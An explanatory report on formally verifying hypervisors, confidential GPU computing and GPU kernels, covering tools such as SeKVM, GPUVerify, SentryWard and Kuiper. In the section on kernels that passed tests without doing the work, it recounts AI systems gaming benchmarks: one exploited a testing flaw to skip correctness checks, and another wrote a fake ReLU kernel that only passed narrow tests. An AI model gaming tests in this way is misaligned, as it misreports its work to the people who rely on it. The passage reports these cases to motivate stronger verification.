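Amazon wrote a new component for its proof, but *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li et al., 2021) showed that engineers can retrofit a widely used hypervisor for verification. KVM is part of Linux, and together they have more than two million lines of code, far too many to verify. The researchers split the Arm version of KVM into a small, highly privileged core and a large remainder whose correctness the proof does not assume. The core has 3,800 lines, less than 0.2 percent of the total. Verification took two person-years, and the resulting system, SeKVM, runs real applications only modestly slower than ordinary KVM.

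The untrusted part of SeKVM proposes which page of memory to give a virtual machine. The core checks that the page does not belong to another virtual machine or to the core itself, removes it from the untrusted part's table, and only then gives it to the new owner. When a virtual machine releases a page, the core fills it with zeros. The proof holds for any behaviour of the untrusted part, so an attacker who takes over the server's Linux kernel cannot read the virtual machines' private data.

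SeKVM runs on several processor cores at once, which makes confidentiality harder to prove. Li and colleagues give the example of a routine that should enter page p into a virtual machine's second-stage table. A faulty version first enters page p + 1, then corrects the entry to p. It holds a lock throughout, so no other part of the hypervisor can read the wrong entry, and the final table is correct. But the processor's address-translation hardware does not check the lock. If page p + 1 belongs to another customer, a program running on a second core can read that page before the entry is corrected.

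Earlier refinement methods would have accepted the faulty routine, because they compared only the tables before and after the locked section. The SeKVM team's method also compares what the hardware could read in between. The correct routine exposes only the old and new tables, but the faulty one also exposes a third version that the specification does not allow, so the proof fails.

Most of the bugs that verification exposed in the team's first version appeared only during the noninterference proofs, when the code already matched its specification but the specification was insecure. To allow deliberate releases such as encrypted network traffic, the researchers replace the released value in the model with a number that depends only on the recipient's state. The proof can then succeed despite the permitted release, but it still fails if private data escapes by another route.

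### Virtual machines that do not trust the hypervisor

Customers of the Nitro system still have to trust Amazon to run the software it has described. Confidential virtual machines are meant to reduce the need for this trust. In AMD's version, called SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the memory of each virtual machine with a separate key and records which machine owns each page. The cloud provider's hypervisor can still shut a machine down, but should be unable to read the machine's data or alter it unnoticed.

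If customers do not trust the hypervisor, it can no longer manage keys or perform other security services for them. A small security module inside the virtual machine, more privileged than the guest operating system, performs these services instead. Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) built such a module, *VeriSMo*, in Rust and verified it with Verus. They proved that it is functionally correct, protects the virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity, and does not let secrets influence public values.

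The main difficulty was that a hostile hypervisor can interrupt the module at any moment and change the state of the hardware. For instance, each page has a setting that determines whether the processor encrypts it. If the module turns off encryption for a page and then writes a secret there, the hypervisor can read the secret. The team therefore divided the proof into two layers. The upper layer is an abstract model of the hardware and the hypervisor. In this model, the team proved that a virtual machine's data stays safe whatever the hypervisor does, as long as the module meets certain preconditions whenever it changes a page table or another hardware setting. The lower layer is the actual code, which the team proved always meets those preconditions.

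Verus checks the whole proof in about six minutes on a 32-core machine, and VeriSMo runs about as fast as a comparable module written in C. The team also found a subtle confidentiality requirement that AMD had overlooked in its own security module, even though that module was written in Rust. They trusted AMD's processor and a cryptographic library that others had verified, and excluded physical attacks from the threat model. They also had to modify the guest's Linux kernel, because the mainstream version did not yet support a protected interrupt mode that VeriSMo requires.

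### Devices that reach memory directly

Page tables in the processor control only what the processor's own instructions can reach. Accelerators, network cards and disks use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's memory without going through the processor. Without another safeguard, a customer who controls a GPU could order it to copy another customer's data. To prevent this, servers have a separate translation unit for devices, called an IOMMU, or SMMU on Arm processors. According to QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices*, it restricts devices much as page tables restrict the processor. Some Arm boards, however, do not provide the information QNX's software needs to tell individual PCI devices apart.

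SeKVM's proof covers this kind of access. SeKVM's core has full control of the SMMU, and device drivers must go through the core to change the device tables. Before the core gives a page to a virtual machine, it checks that no device assigned elsewhere can access that page. SeKVM, a research system from 2021, went further in this respect than the Nitro Isolation Engine's current proof, which does not yet include PCI device management.

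Another candidate is NOVA, a small open-source hypervisor from the security company BlueRock. In June 2026, BlueRock added device isolation on AMD servers and promoted it for shared AI infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026). The new code can restrict each device's memory access page by page. The project is still experimental, and BlueRock keeps NOVA's specifications and proofs on a separate development branch, so the release may contain code without a proof.

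Accelerator drivers are large, and nobody has proved one correct. BlueRock's chief executive, Harold Byun, told Help Net Security that drivers are usually the lowest-quality part of an operating system. This is less of a problem when a virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, because the driver runs inside that machine and a correct device table confines the damage to the customer who runs it. But when several customers share one GPU, the table cannot separate them, because all their data is already on the device. Their separation depends on the GPU's own hardware and firmware, and possibly on a shared driver.

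No cloud provider appears to have put a verified isolation layer around its accelerators yet. Amazon uses the Nitro Isolation Engine on all the Graviton5 servers it rents out, which were general-purpose models at the engine's launch. In December 2026, it presented six more Graviton5 server types. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* describes them as designed for large memory, local storage, fast networking and work such as chip design, and none is an accelerator model. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports that Amazon's newest GPU servers, which use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, became available at the same event, but it does not indicate that the engine protects them. Even if Amazon runs the engine on some accelerator servers, the proof does not cover the code that manages their devices.

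Amazon's Nitro Sandboxes, its other recent isolation product, don't fill the gap either. They place each group of containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists the lack of GPU passthrough, the direct assignment of a GPU to a virtual machine, among their limitations. For AI workloads, Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026) points to the system's design and to attestation. Its claims about proof concern only the isolation of virtual machines.

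### Confidential computing on GPUs

Attestation lets a customer check remotely what a machine is running. The machine computes a fingerprint of its firmware and settings, then signs it with a key built into the chip. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches an approved version, the customer can send confidential data.

NVIDIA's GPUs combine attestation with encryption in a confidential-computing mode, introduced with the Hopper generation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines how this works on the H100. The GPU accepts only firmware with a trusted signature, such as NVIDIA's. The driver in a confidential virtual machine then agrees on encryption keys with a control processor on the GPU. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a shared buffer outside its private memory. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts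 it and works on it in a protected region, which can make up about 90 percent of the GPU's memory. The cloud provider's software can access the buffer but cannot decrypt its contents. Before another customer gets the GPU, a security processor on the chip erases the memory.

Each of these steps suggests a reasonable theorem to prove, for instance that the protected region never contains data from an earlier customer. But outsiders can't attempt such a proof, because the driver's kernel module was the only open-source component when Gu and colleagues did their study. They pieced together the rest from patents, presentations and experiments, and sometimes had to guess. The patents and a presentation identify different security processors as the source of the attestation report. Both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, so the discrepancy makes no difference to users, but anyone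 writing a formal specification would have to resolve it.

Attestation cannot replace a proof because it only identifies the firmware, and firmware with a valid signature can still have bugs, as Gu and colleagues point out. A proof also needs attestation, because without it a customer cannot tell whether the server is running the verified version. For GPUs, the vendor that writes the firmware currently also provides the attestation, and customers have to trust that vendor's judgement that the firmware is sound.

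The GPU's memory is also unencrypted in this mode. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections inside, which the company considers highly impractical. The threat model also excludes denial of service.

Links between accelerators create another gap. A model too large for one GPU has to send intermediate results to others, so an isolation proof would have to cover those links and any switches the data passes through. When Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025, NVIDIA had disabled multi-GPU confidential mode in the then-current Hopper release. NVIDIA's release notes for the later Blackwell B200 describe a production-ready mode that assigns one GPU to each confidential virtual machine and still passes data through an encrypted buffer.

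The extra encryption and copying take time. AMD's SEV Trusted I/O lets a confidential virtual machine check a device's identity and configuration and, if they are acceptable, give the device direct access to private memory. This can improve performance, but it also adds the device to the trusted computing base. A proof of confidentiality for the virtual machine would then have to assume that the accelerator's firmware never misuses its access.

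### Timing and power

Li and colleagues exclude side channels, which leak information indirectly through effects such as timing or power consumption. The noninterference formula shows why a proof can miss them. Suppose machine A reads one of two memory locations, depending on a secret bit, and reading one of them, but not the other, pushes some of machine v's data out of a cache that the machines share. The data is still in main memory, so V(σ, v) has not changed and the theorem holds. But v's next access to that data takes longer, and if v has a clock, it can work out the bit.

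Ruling this out would require including the cache and the clock in the model and proving that what v can measure doesn't depend on A's secrets. That requires exact knowledge of the hardware's timing, which chip makers rarely publish in enough detail. GPUs are especially difficult because thousands of threads compete for the same memory and arithmetic units.

Careful programming can remove some leaks without such a model. Zhou and colleagues, like HACL*'s developers, require that the memory addresses their code accesses do not depend on secrets. This protects the module from the attack above, but not the customer's programs that run beside it. Leaks through power consumption are harder to prevent in software, because a circuit's power use can vary with the numbers it processes even when the program performs the same steps. An attacker with sensors near the server could try to exploit this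 variation, which a proof about page tables does not cover.

### What engineers have proved below the driver

Closed firmware can still have proofs, even if only the vendor can check them. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) summarizes a talk by two NVIDIA engineers, who said that each of the company's chipsets contains 10 to 40 small control processors. NVIDIA had shipped more than a billion of these processors by 2024. It built its own separation kernel for them and writes selected firmware modules in SPARK, the language used for the iFACTS air traffic system.

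The project began in late 2018 with a trial. According to AdaCore's *NVIDIA*, a small team took three months to convert nearly all the code of two security-critical programs from C to SPARK. One program was a root of trust, which starts the chain of checks that a chip's software is genuine. NVIDIA has since used SPARK for start-up code, parts of an isolation kernel and code that authenticates the GPU's firmware image. One engineer compared SPARK modules with their C equivalents and found nearly identical machine code and no loss of speed. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so its accounts emphasize the successes, but they quote NVIDIA's engineers by name.

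Most of these proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or accesses outside an array. An NVIDIA manager estimated that this rules out about 70 percent of common vulnerabilities. The code can still contain logic errors, such as a signature check that accepts every signature. NVIDIA has also proved that some critical code behaves exactly like a formal model.

Much of the surrounding firmware is still in C or assembly. When a SPARK module calls such code, the tools can prove that the call meets the preconditions, but engineers have to test whether the result is right.

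Chip makers have used formal methods on arithmetic circuits for decades. The best-known reason is a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, discovered in 1994. A table used for division lacked a few entries, so the chip occasionally returned slightly wrong quotients, and Intel took a $475 million charge. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, proof assistants based on higher-order logic have been used to verify hardware designs and floating-point algorithms since the 1990s.

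Arithmetic operations have definitions as precise as those of cryptographic operations. A multiplier, for example, should return the exact product, rounded to a nearby number that the format can represent. Tests can cover every case for the very short numbers common in AI, since two 8-bit inputs have only 65,536 combinations. But accelerators also multiply and add many numbers in one operation, and four pairs of 16-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, too many to test.

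Accelerator makers seem to publish little about which of these larger units they have verified. A proof about a chip's design also assumes that the factory built the chip correctly and that the chip hasn't worn out. A defective chip can return wrong numbers even if its design has been proved correct, so operators still have to test the hardware they install.

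## Proving GPU code free of data races

Testing is a poor way to find mistakes in how the threads of a GPU kernel share memory. Such mistakes may appear only under rare timings, so a faulty kernel can pass the same test many times (Wu, Vennam et al., *SentryWard*, 2026). Early verifiers therefore focused on proving that a kernel has no data races. Newer ones must also handle GPUs that copy data and multiply matrices in the background while the threads keep running.

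### Threads, warps and barriers

Every thread runs the same kernel code but uses its own number to work out which data to process. *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA GPUs group these threads. A warp is 32 threads that issue their instructions together. A block contains up to 1,024 threads and has a small, fast shared memory that other blocks cannot reach. All blocks can use the GPU's larger global memory. The threads of a block can also wait at a barrier until all of them have arrived.

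Suppose a kernel should move the elements of an array one place to the left. The array a has 257 elements, and thread i of a 256-thread block runs this code:

x = a[i+1]; a[i] = x

Thread 3 reads a[4] and thread 4 writes to it, and nothing determines which happens first. If a[4] contains 40 and a[5] contains 50, thread 3 should copy 40 into a[3]. But if thread 4 writes first, a[4] already contains 50, so thread 3 copies 50 instead.

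A test may well miss this. Threads 3 and 4 belong to the same warp, and if the warp performs all its reads before any of its writes, the result is correct. Threads 31 and 32 have the same conflict over a[32] but belong to different warps, so the error appears only if the second warp writes a[32] before the first reads it.

A barrier between the two steps repairs the kernel:

x = a[i+1]; barrier; a[i] = x

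Each thread now keeps its value in a private variable until every thread has finished reading. After the barrier, each thread writes a different element, so no two accesses conflict.

Barriers can themselves cause a fault called barrier divergence. If only some threads take the branch that contains a barrier, they may wait for threads that never arrive. CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, also requires all threads to meet at the same barrier instruction, so putting a separate barrier in each half of an if-else statement is an error if threads take both branches.

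### How GPUVerify reduces thousands of threads to two

Donaldson's group began work on GPUVerify with Microsoft Research in 2011. *GPUVerify* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2012) describes how the tool turns a parallel kernel into a sequential program that an ordinary verifier can check.

A race-free kernel whose threads synchronize only at barriers gives the same result whatever order the threads run in, because between two barriers no thread can affect what another reads. GPUVerify therefore checks only one order of execution for races. This is enough even if the kernel has a race, because every order produces the same values until the first race occurs. The two conflicting accesses then appear between the same pair of barriers, whichever order the tool checks.

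A sequential program that simulates thousands of threads would be far too large to verify. A race involves only two threads, so GPUVerify models just two, numbered i and j, where i and j can be any two different values. A proof for i and j therefore covers every pair of threads. Because the other threads can still change shared memory, the tool assumes that a read from shared memory could return any value.

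For each stretch of code between barriers, GPUVerify records one thread's memory accesses and compares them with the other's. In the faulty shift kernel, thread i reads a[i+1] and thread j writes a[j], so the proof needs i + 1 ≠ j for every two different threads. The SMT solver can refute this with i = 3 and j = 4. In the repaired kernel, the barrier separates the reads from the writes, so the tool only has to show that a[i] and a[j] are different elements, which follows from i ≠ j.

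Proofs about loops require invariants. Suppose 256 threads clear an array of 1,024 elements, and thread i clears elements i, i + 256, i + 512 and i + 768. A suitable invariant is that every index written by thread i has remainder i when divided by 256. Indices written by different threads therefore have different remainders, so no two threads write to the same element.

GPUVerify's developers did not expect GPU programmers to write such statements, so the tool generates many candidates from patterns common in real kernels and discards those it cannot prove. For the clearing kernel, one candidate might be that thread i has written only to element i. This is true after the first round but false after the second, so the tool drops it. It keeps discarding candidates until all the remaining ones hold at the start of the loop and one more round preserves them. This removes every false candidate,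 but those that remain may be too weak to prove that the kernel has no races.

*The design and implementation of a verification technique for GPU kernels* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2015) reports an evaluation of the tool on 162 kernels from public and commercial sources. The tool verified many of them automatically and efficiently. According to Donaldson, it exposed several real races in public benchmark suites. Rightware, a Finnish benchmarking company, used it to show that its own suite had no races and found a defect in the process.

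One of GPUVerify's limits was that it raised false alarms. Suppose thread i writes to a[p[i]], where p is a table in shared memory that other threads have filled with the numbers 0 to 255 in some order. The entries are all different, so there is no race. But GPUVerify's analysis allows p to contain any values, including duplicates, so it reports a race. Users had to write an invariant by hand to rule out duplicates. Donaldson says that few kernels depended on data in this way, so the two-thread simplification was a good trade-off.

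Donaldson concludes that unpredictability limited GPUVerify more than kernel size did. When the invariants it guessed were too weak, it reported false races that looked just like real ones. Some kernels verified quickly and others took very long, and switching to another SMT solver could change which ones were slow. Simplifying a program sometimes made the proof much slower. *Checking Data-Race Freedom of GPU Kernels, Compositionally* (Cogumbreiro, Lange and colleagues, 2021) presents Faial, a later tool designed to reduce false alarms and handle larger kernels by analysing a summary of how the threads access shared memory.

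### Why current AI kernels need other methods

GPUVerify's developers had in mind kernels in which all the threads of a block load data, wait at a barrier and then compute. Fast kernels for current AI models often give different jobs to different warps instead. One warp, the producer, uses a dedicated copying unit to load the next tile of a matrix into shared memory. Meanwhile another warp, the consumer, uses the tensor cores (circuits for multiplying small matrices) to process the current tile.

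The copying unit and the tensor cores work asynchronously, so a thread that starts an operation continues without waiting for the result. A thread can therefore race with itself, for example by starting a multiplication and reading the result before the tensor core has written it. A check that compares two different threads would miss such a race.

Kernels can also synchronize without barriers. One thread can write data and then set a flag with a "release" operation, and a second thread that sees the flag set through an "acquire" operation can then safely read the data. Other kernels hand out work through a shared counter, so the threads may do different jobs in each run even if the final result is always the same. In both cases, checking one order of execution no longer covers the others.

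GPUs also have a weak memory model. A memory model is the set of rules that determine which values a read may return, and a weak one lets threads see writes in a different order from the one in which another thread made them. Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, explain the rules for PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, with a small example. A memory location x contains 0. Thread 0 writes 1 to it, both threads meet at a barrier, and thread 1 reads x. This creates a chain of events:

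thread 0 writes x → thread 0 arrives at the barrier → thread 1 leaves the barrier → thread 1 reads x

The chain links the write to the read, so the read must return 1. Without the barrier, there is no chain, and the read may return 0 or 1.

Such a chain is not always enough when the copying unit is involved. PTX treats ordinary accesses and asynchronous copies as separate routes to memory, and a kernel usually needs an additional instruction, called a proxy fence, to order accesses on different routes. *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes this problem in some of the PyTorch developers' kernels. These kernels read a tile, waited at a barrier and then started an asynchronous copy of the next tile into the same part of shared memory. The barrier did not reliably stop the new tile from overwriting the old one too early, so the kernels occasionally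 produced wrong outputs. Adding a fence after the threads had finished reading fixed the problem.

### SentryWard and barriers that open too early

SentryWard, from Carnegie Mellon University and collaborators, verifies kernels in which different warps perform different tasks. It takes a kernel's PTX code as input, so it works whether a person, a compiler or an AI agent wrote the original code.

The main difficulty is a newer type of barrier called an mbarrier, which can wait for asynchronous copies as well as threads. An mbarrier has two counters, one for pending arrivals and one for data still being copied. When both reach zero, the mbarrier lets the waiting threads through and resets for the next round.

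Suppose a consumer needs two tiles, A and B, of 8,192 numbers each, and the mbarrier expects one arrival. The producer arrives and announces 16,384 numbers in a single step. The counters are then 0 and 16,384, and they are both zero only after the copies of A and B have finished.

A faulty producer might announce each tile separately. It arrives, announces 8,192 numbers for A and starts copying A, then announces another 8,192 for B and starts copying B. This works as long as the producer announces B before the copy of A finishes. Otherwise both counters are briefly at zero, the mbarrier opens, and the consumer multiplies A by whatever is in the space reserved for B.

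To find such faults, SentryWard simulates the kernel once and records which round of each mbarrier every operation belongs to. It then builds a graph of the orderings that the program and its barriers enforce, and checks whether any other execution could move an operation to a different round. One check looks for a group of updates that could happen first and bring both counters to zero while other updates are still outstanding. In the example, this group is the announcement for A and the completed copy of A. The number of possible groups grows exponentially, so Wu and colleagues convert the search into a minimum-cut problem, for which fast algorithms exist.

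A kernel within the tool's scope provably passes these checks if and only if all executions agree on the rounds. A single graph then describes every execution, so GPUVerify's shortcut works for a class of kernels where it would otherwise fail. SentryWard excludes races by checking that the graph orders every pair of conflicting accesses. It also checks that a kernel does not release memory while an operation is still using it. A kernel that passes always computes the same function of its inputs, and SentryWard compares this function with a reference program in PyTorch.

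Wu and colleagues ran SentryWard on 189 configurations from 12 GPU libraries and compilers, where a configuration is a kernel with fixed array sizes and numbers of threads. The tool verified 105 of them, in a median time of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors: 33 for the allocation and release of resources, 18 for races, 8 for barrier faults and 5 for undefined behaviour. Two more configurations computed wrong results for some inputs. The tool could not handle 17 because their control flow depended on data, and one exceeded its resource limit.

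One of the races was in FlashMLA, a library for attention, the step in which a language model weighs the tokens it has read. Threads exchanged values through a shared buffer and then reused the buffer without waiting for one another. The kernel passed all 1,534 tests, but when the researchers added a delay just before the last read, 637 of the tests gave wrong outputs. FlashMLA's developers confirmed and fixed the fault.

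Some findings don't affect the compiled kernel. Code in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of matrix kernels, released memory without waiting for a read to finish, but the compiler had added the missing wait. The code was still wrong, because another compiler version might not add it.

SentryWard can also find synchronization that a kernel does not need. The researchers removed unnecessary waits and barriers from 83 of 95 kernels and rechecked each result. The median reduction in running time was 1 percent, but one kernel became 15 percent faster.

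Each of these proofs covers only one configuration, so a kernel verified for one matrix size could still fail for another. The kernel's branches and loop lengths cannot depend on the data. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, by Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, presents a tool called Volta that has the same restriction. SentryWard also ignores rounding and assumes that all threads see a write immediately. It does not check fences, so it would not have caught the bug the PyTorch developers described.

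TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, covers all iterations of a loop symbolically and also proves that kernels terminate. According to *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026), it verified 83 of 149 kernel instances, and the other 66 revealed 38 bugs, 7 of which involved data races. One race in FlashAttention-4, a recent version of a widely used attention kernel, did not appear in any of 17,760 test runs.

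### A model of PTX in Lean

Koska and colleagues, from the company SF Tensor, defined the possible executions of PTX programs in the proof assistant Lean. Their definition covers acquire-release synchronization, fences and branches that depend on data. They chose generality over automation, so each kernel needs its own proof.

The model first treats each thread as a sequential program. Whenever a thread needs information from outside, such as the contents of a memory location, it receives an arbitrary value. The model then combines the threads and keeps only the executions in which all these values are consistent with the memory model. A correctness proof must cover every remaining execution.

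The smallest example of shared work has two threads and a counter that starts at 0. Each thread adds 1 to the counter in an indivisible step and receives the old value. A thread that receives 0 sets x to 1, and a thread that receives 1 sets y to 2. The model at first allows the counter to return any value, but the memory model's rules for indivisible updates then force one thread to receive 0 and the other to receive 1. Either thread can go first, but every completed execution ends with x = 1, y = 2 and the counter at 2.

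The team proved that seven such programs compute the right results:

| Program | PTX instructions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling and shifting each number in a list | 18 | 1,077 |
| Matrix multiplication, one thread per result | 42 | 1,923 |
| Matrix multiplication on tensor cores of the older Ampere generation | 94 | 5,418 |
| Matrix multiplication on Hopper tensor cores, with overlapping copies | 98 | 16,973 |
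| FlashAttention, one thread per result | 67 | 2,045 |
| Mixture of experts, as three kernels in sequence | 120 | 5,722 |
| Two threads sharing work through a counter | 15 | 876 |

The two tensor-core programs are almost the same length, but the Hopper version needed three times as much proof. It loads the next tiles while it multiplies the current ones, so the proof must track which copies have finished and when each buffer is free again.

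The FlashAttention proof shows that the kernel's running totals always correspond to the part of the input processed so far. The mixture-of-experts program sends each token to one of two small networks and then collects the results. The correctness proof for its whole sequence of kernels uses the memory left by each kernel as the starting memory of the next.

The model has 2,629 lines of definitions, which people have to check. Where NVIDIA's documentation is ambiguous, the model allows more outcomes. Some correct kernels may therefore be impossible to prove correct, but a wrong kernel should not pass. The team also proved that each program has at least one complete execution, because if a mistake in the model excluded every execution, any claim about all executions would be trivially true.

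These programs are much simpler than the kernels that companies run. The team wrote the PTX by hand because compilers produce optimized code that is harder to reason about. Their FlashAttention lacks most of the techniques that make the usual versions fast. The model treats floating-point numbers as exact and has no instructions for the tensor cores of the newer Blackwell GPUs. It also does not cover kernels that run at the same time or on several GPUs. The proofs show that a kernel's result is right if it finishes, but not that it finishes.

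Koska and colleagues also assume that the kernel never does anything PTX leaves undefined, and that the compiler and the chip follow the PTX rules. Removing the assumption about the chip would require proofs like those in Lee's 2026 MIT thesis, *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation*.

In November 2026, Bohan Hou and Tianqi Chen presented TxVerify, another Lean project aimed at PTX kernels used in production. According to Wu and colleagues, it uses AI agents to help prove that kernels are safe, terminate and compute the right results, with the assumptions for each kernel stated explicitly.

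### Kuiper and ownership of memory

Kuiper is a language for writing new kernels together with their proofs. It builds on F*, the language used to build the HACL* cryptographic library, and compiles to CUDA. Its proofs use separation logic, in which a thread may access a memory location only if it holds permission for that location. Many threads can each hold a share of the permission, which lets them read the location, but a thread needs the whole permission to write to it.

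In the faulty shift kernel, thread 3 needs a share of the permission for a[4] at the same time as thread 4 needs all of it. This is impossible, so the proof fails. In the repaired kernel, each thread i starts with permission for a[i+1], gives it up at the barrier and receives permission for a[i] in return. Thread 3 therefore passes the permission for a[4] to thread 4. Thread 0 also starts with the permission for a[0], which no thread reads. The programmer has to prove that the permissions given up by all the threads include all the permissions they receive, so no element can end up with two owners.

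Tracking permissions in this way also works for entire kernels. In a matrix multiplication with 1,024 threads, each thread gets 1/1,024 of the permission for the two input matrices and the whole permission for one element of the result. The programmer proves that a single thread computes its element correctly, whatever the thread's number. Kuiper's rule for launching kernels then combines the guarantees for each thread into a theorem about the whole result matrix.

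Martínez and colleagues used this approach to verify an optimized matrix multiplication that divides its work into tiles at two levels and uses tensor cores. The proof does not depend on how the matrices are arranged in memory, so one proof covers versions for programs that store them differently, such as PyTorch and llama.cpp. The generated code is as fast as comparable handwritten CUDA and competitive with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. In June 2026, a talk at the programming languages conference PLDI presented Kuiper versions of all 100 basic tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing GPU kernels. AI agents wrote almost all of the code.

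NVIDIA has never published a formal definition of CUDA, so Kuiper's developers based their model on their best reading of the documentation. The model cannot yet express the rule that threads must meet at the same barrier instruction, and it does not exclude deadlocks. The proofs ignore floating-point rounding errors. A company would also have to rewrite its existing kernels in Kuiper to benefit.

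Programmers who use Rust may get some of the same protection with less work. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) presents an early preview of a tool that uses Lean to prove that Rust kernels stay within their arrays, have no data races in shared memory and use barriers correctly. The tool does not try to prove that a kernel computes the right result.

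## Proving that a fast GPU kernel computes the right result

A kernel without data races can still compute the wrong result every time. To rule this out, engineers need a specification of the right result. For most AI kernels, they already have one in the simpler version that the fast kernel replaces.

### Why engineers replace simple kernels

The first kernel in a popular tutorial on matrix multiplication follows the textbook definition and reaches about 1 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. According to Driscoll and colleagues, the last kernel reaches 95 percent. It computes the same products and sums, but copies tiles of the matrices into shared memory so that threads can reuse them, loads several numbers at once, and divides the work carefully among the warps.

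Fusion is another common technique. PyTorch normally runs each operation as a separate kernel. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to each entry of the product and then replaces negative entries with zero. The GPU writes the intermediate result to its main memory after each of the first two steps and reads it back for the next. A fused kernel performs all three steps and writes only the final result.

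The simple version of a GPU kernel is often a few lines of PyTorch that a person can check by reading. The natural specification is therefore equivalence, meaning that the fast kernel must return the same output as the simple version for every input. Engineers don't have to define attention or convolution from scratch in a logical language, and they can make the fast kernel as intricate as they like.

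### Kernels that passed tests without doing the work

Language models now write competitive kernels. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that their team won one category of a contest with 245 submissions, and that no human wrote or edited any of the team's kernel code. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a system that passes the correctness tests for all 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. When *KernelBench* (2025) introduced the tasks, models beat PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 percent of them.

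However, a kernel can pass its tests without computing the right result. In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which it said could write kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Sakana later apologized and admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the testing software that let some kernels skip the correctness check. The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports fake speedups of 50 to 120 times from loopholes in KernelBench. Excluding the tasks with such loopholes lowered the system's average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

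In a later example, an incorrect kernel passed without exploiting a flaw in the evaluation code. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench tested it only on numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that simply returned any input with the same shape as the test input. The kernel passed, with a measured speedup of 374 times. It ran a correct ReLU on inputs of other shapes, so tests with different shapes would not have exposed it.

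The researchers added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs caught most of the failures. With these tests and a fairer speed comparison, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average. Most of the drop came from the speed comparison, which let PyTorch use the GPU's tensor cores. A review of 453 kernels that passed the stronger tests and still beat PyTorch found four that exploited the tests.

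The false ReLU could not be proved equivalent to the simple version, because that would require x = max(0, x), which is false for every negative x. But if the simple version contains a mistake, any kernel proved equivalent to it has the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues excluded three KernelBench tasks because the tasks' PyTorch code always returns zero. A kernel that wrote zeros without reading its input would be provably equivalent to that code.

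### What "the same result" means in floating-point arithmetic

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

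(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Fast kernels routinely reorder sums because they divide the work among threads. Suppose a kernel has to add 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1. A simple kernel that adds them from left to right returns 1. A faster kernel might use one thread to add the first and third numbers, which gives 0, and a second thread to add the other two, which gives 2. Its total is 2, which is the exact answer, so the mismatch comes from an error in the simple kernel.

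One way to specify equivalence is to treat all numbers as real numbers and all arithmetic as exact. The two kernels above are then equivalent, since both add the same four numbers. Such a proof rules out missing terms, wrong indices and skipped steps for every input, but it ignores rounding and overflow.

Softmax, a step in attention, is an example of how kernels that are equivalent over the real numbers can give different results in floating point. It turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing e to the power of each score by the sum of all these powers. If one score is 100, the simple formula has to compute e^100, about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the result overflows to infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Fast kernels usually subtract the largest score from all the scores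 first, which avoids the overflow and leaves the exact answer unchanged. Since the two versions are equivalent over the real numbers, one could prove that replacing the version that avoids overflow with the simple formula is correct in real arithmetic, even though it introduces the overflow.

A stricter specification requires every bit of the output to match. This leaves no ambiguity about rounding and suits functions such as ReLU that process each number separately. But the two-thread sum would fail it, as would most fast matrix multiplications. Driscoll and colleagues say that optimized kernels almost never match their reference bit for bit. Even when the bits do match, the proof shows only that the fast kernel makes the same rounding errors as the simple one, and those errors may be large.

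The remaining option is to prove that the output differs from the exact result by no more than some limit. Tests already do this informally when they accept small differences, but a proof would cover every input. For a sum of n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard limit, whatever the order of addition, is approximately

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the numbers' absolute values).

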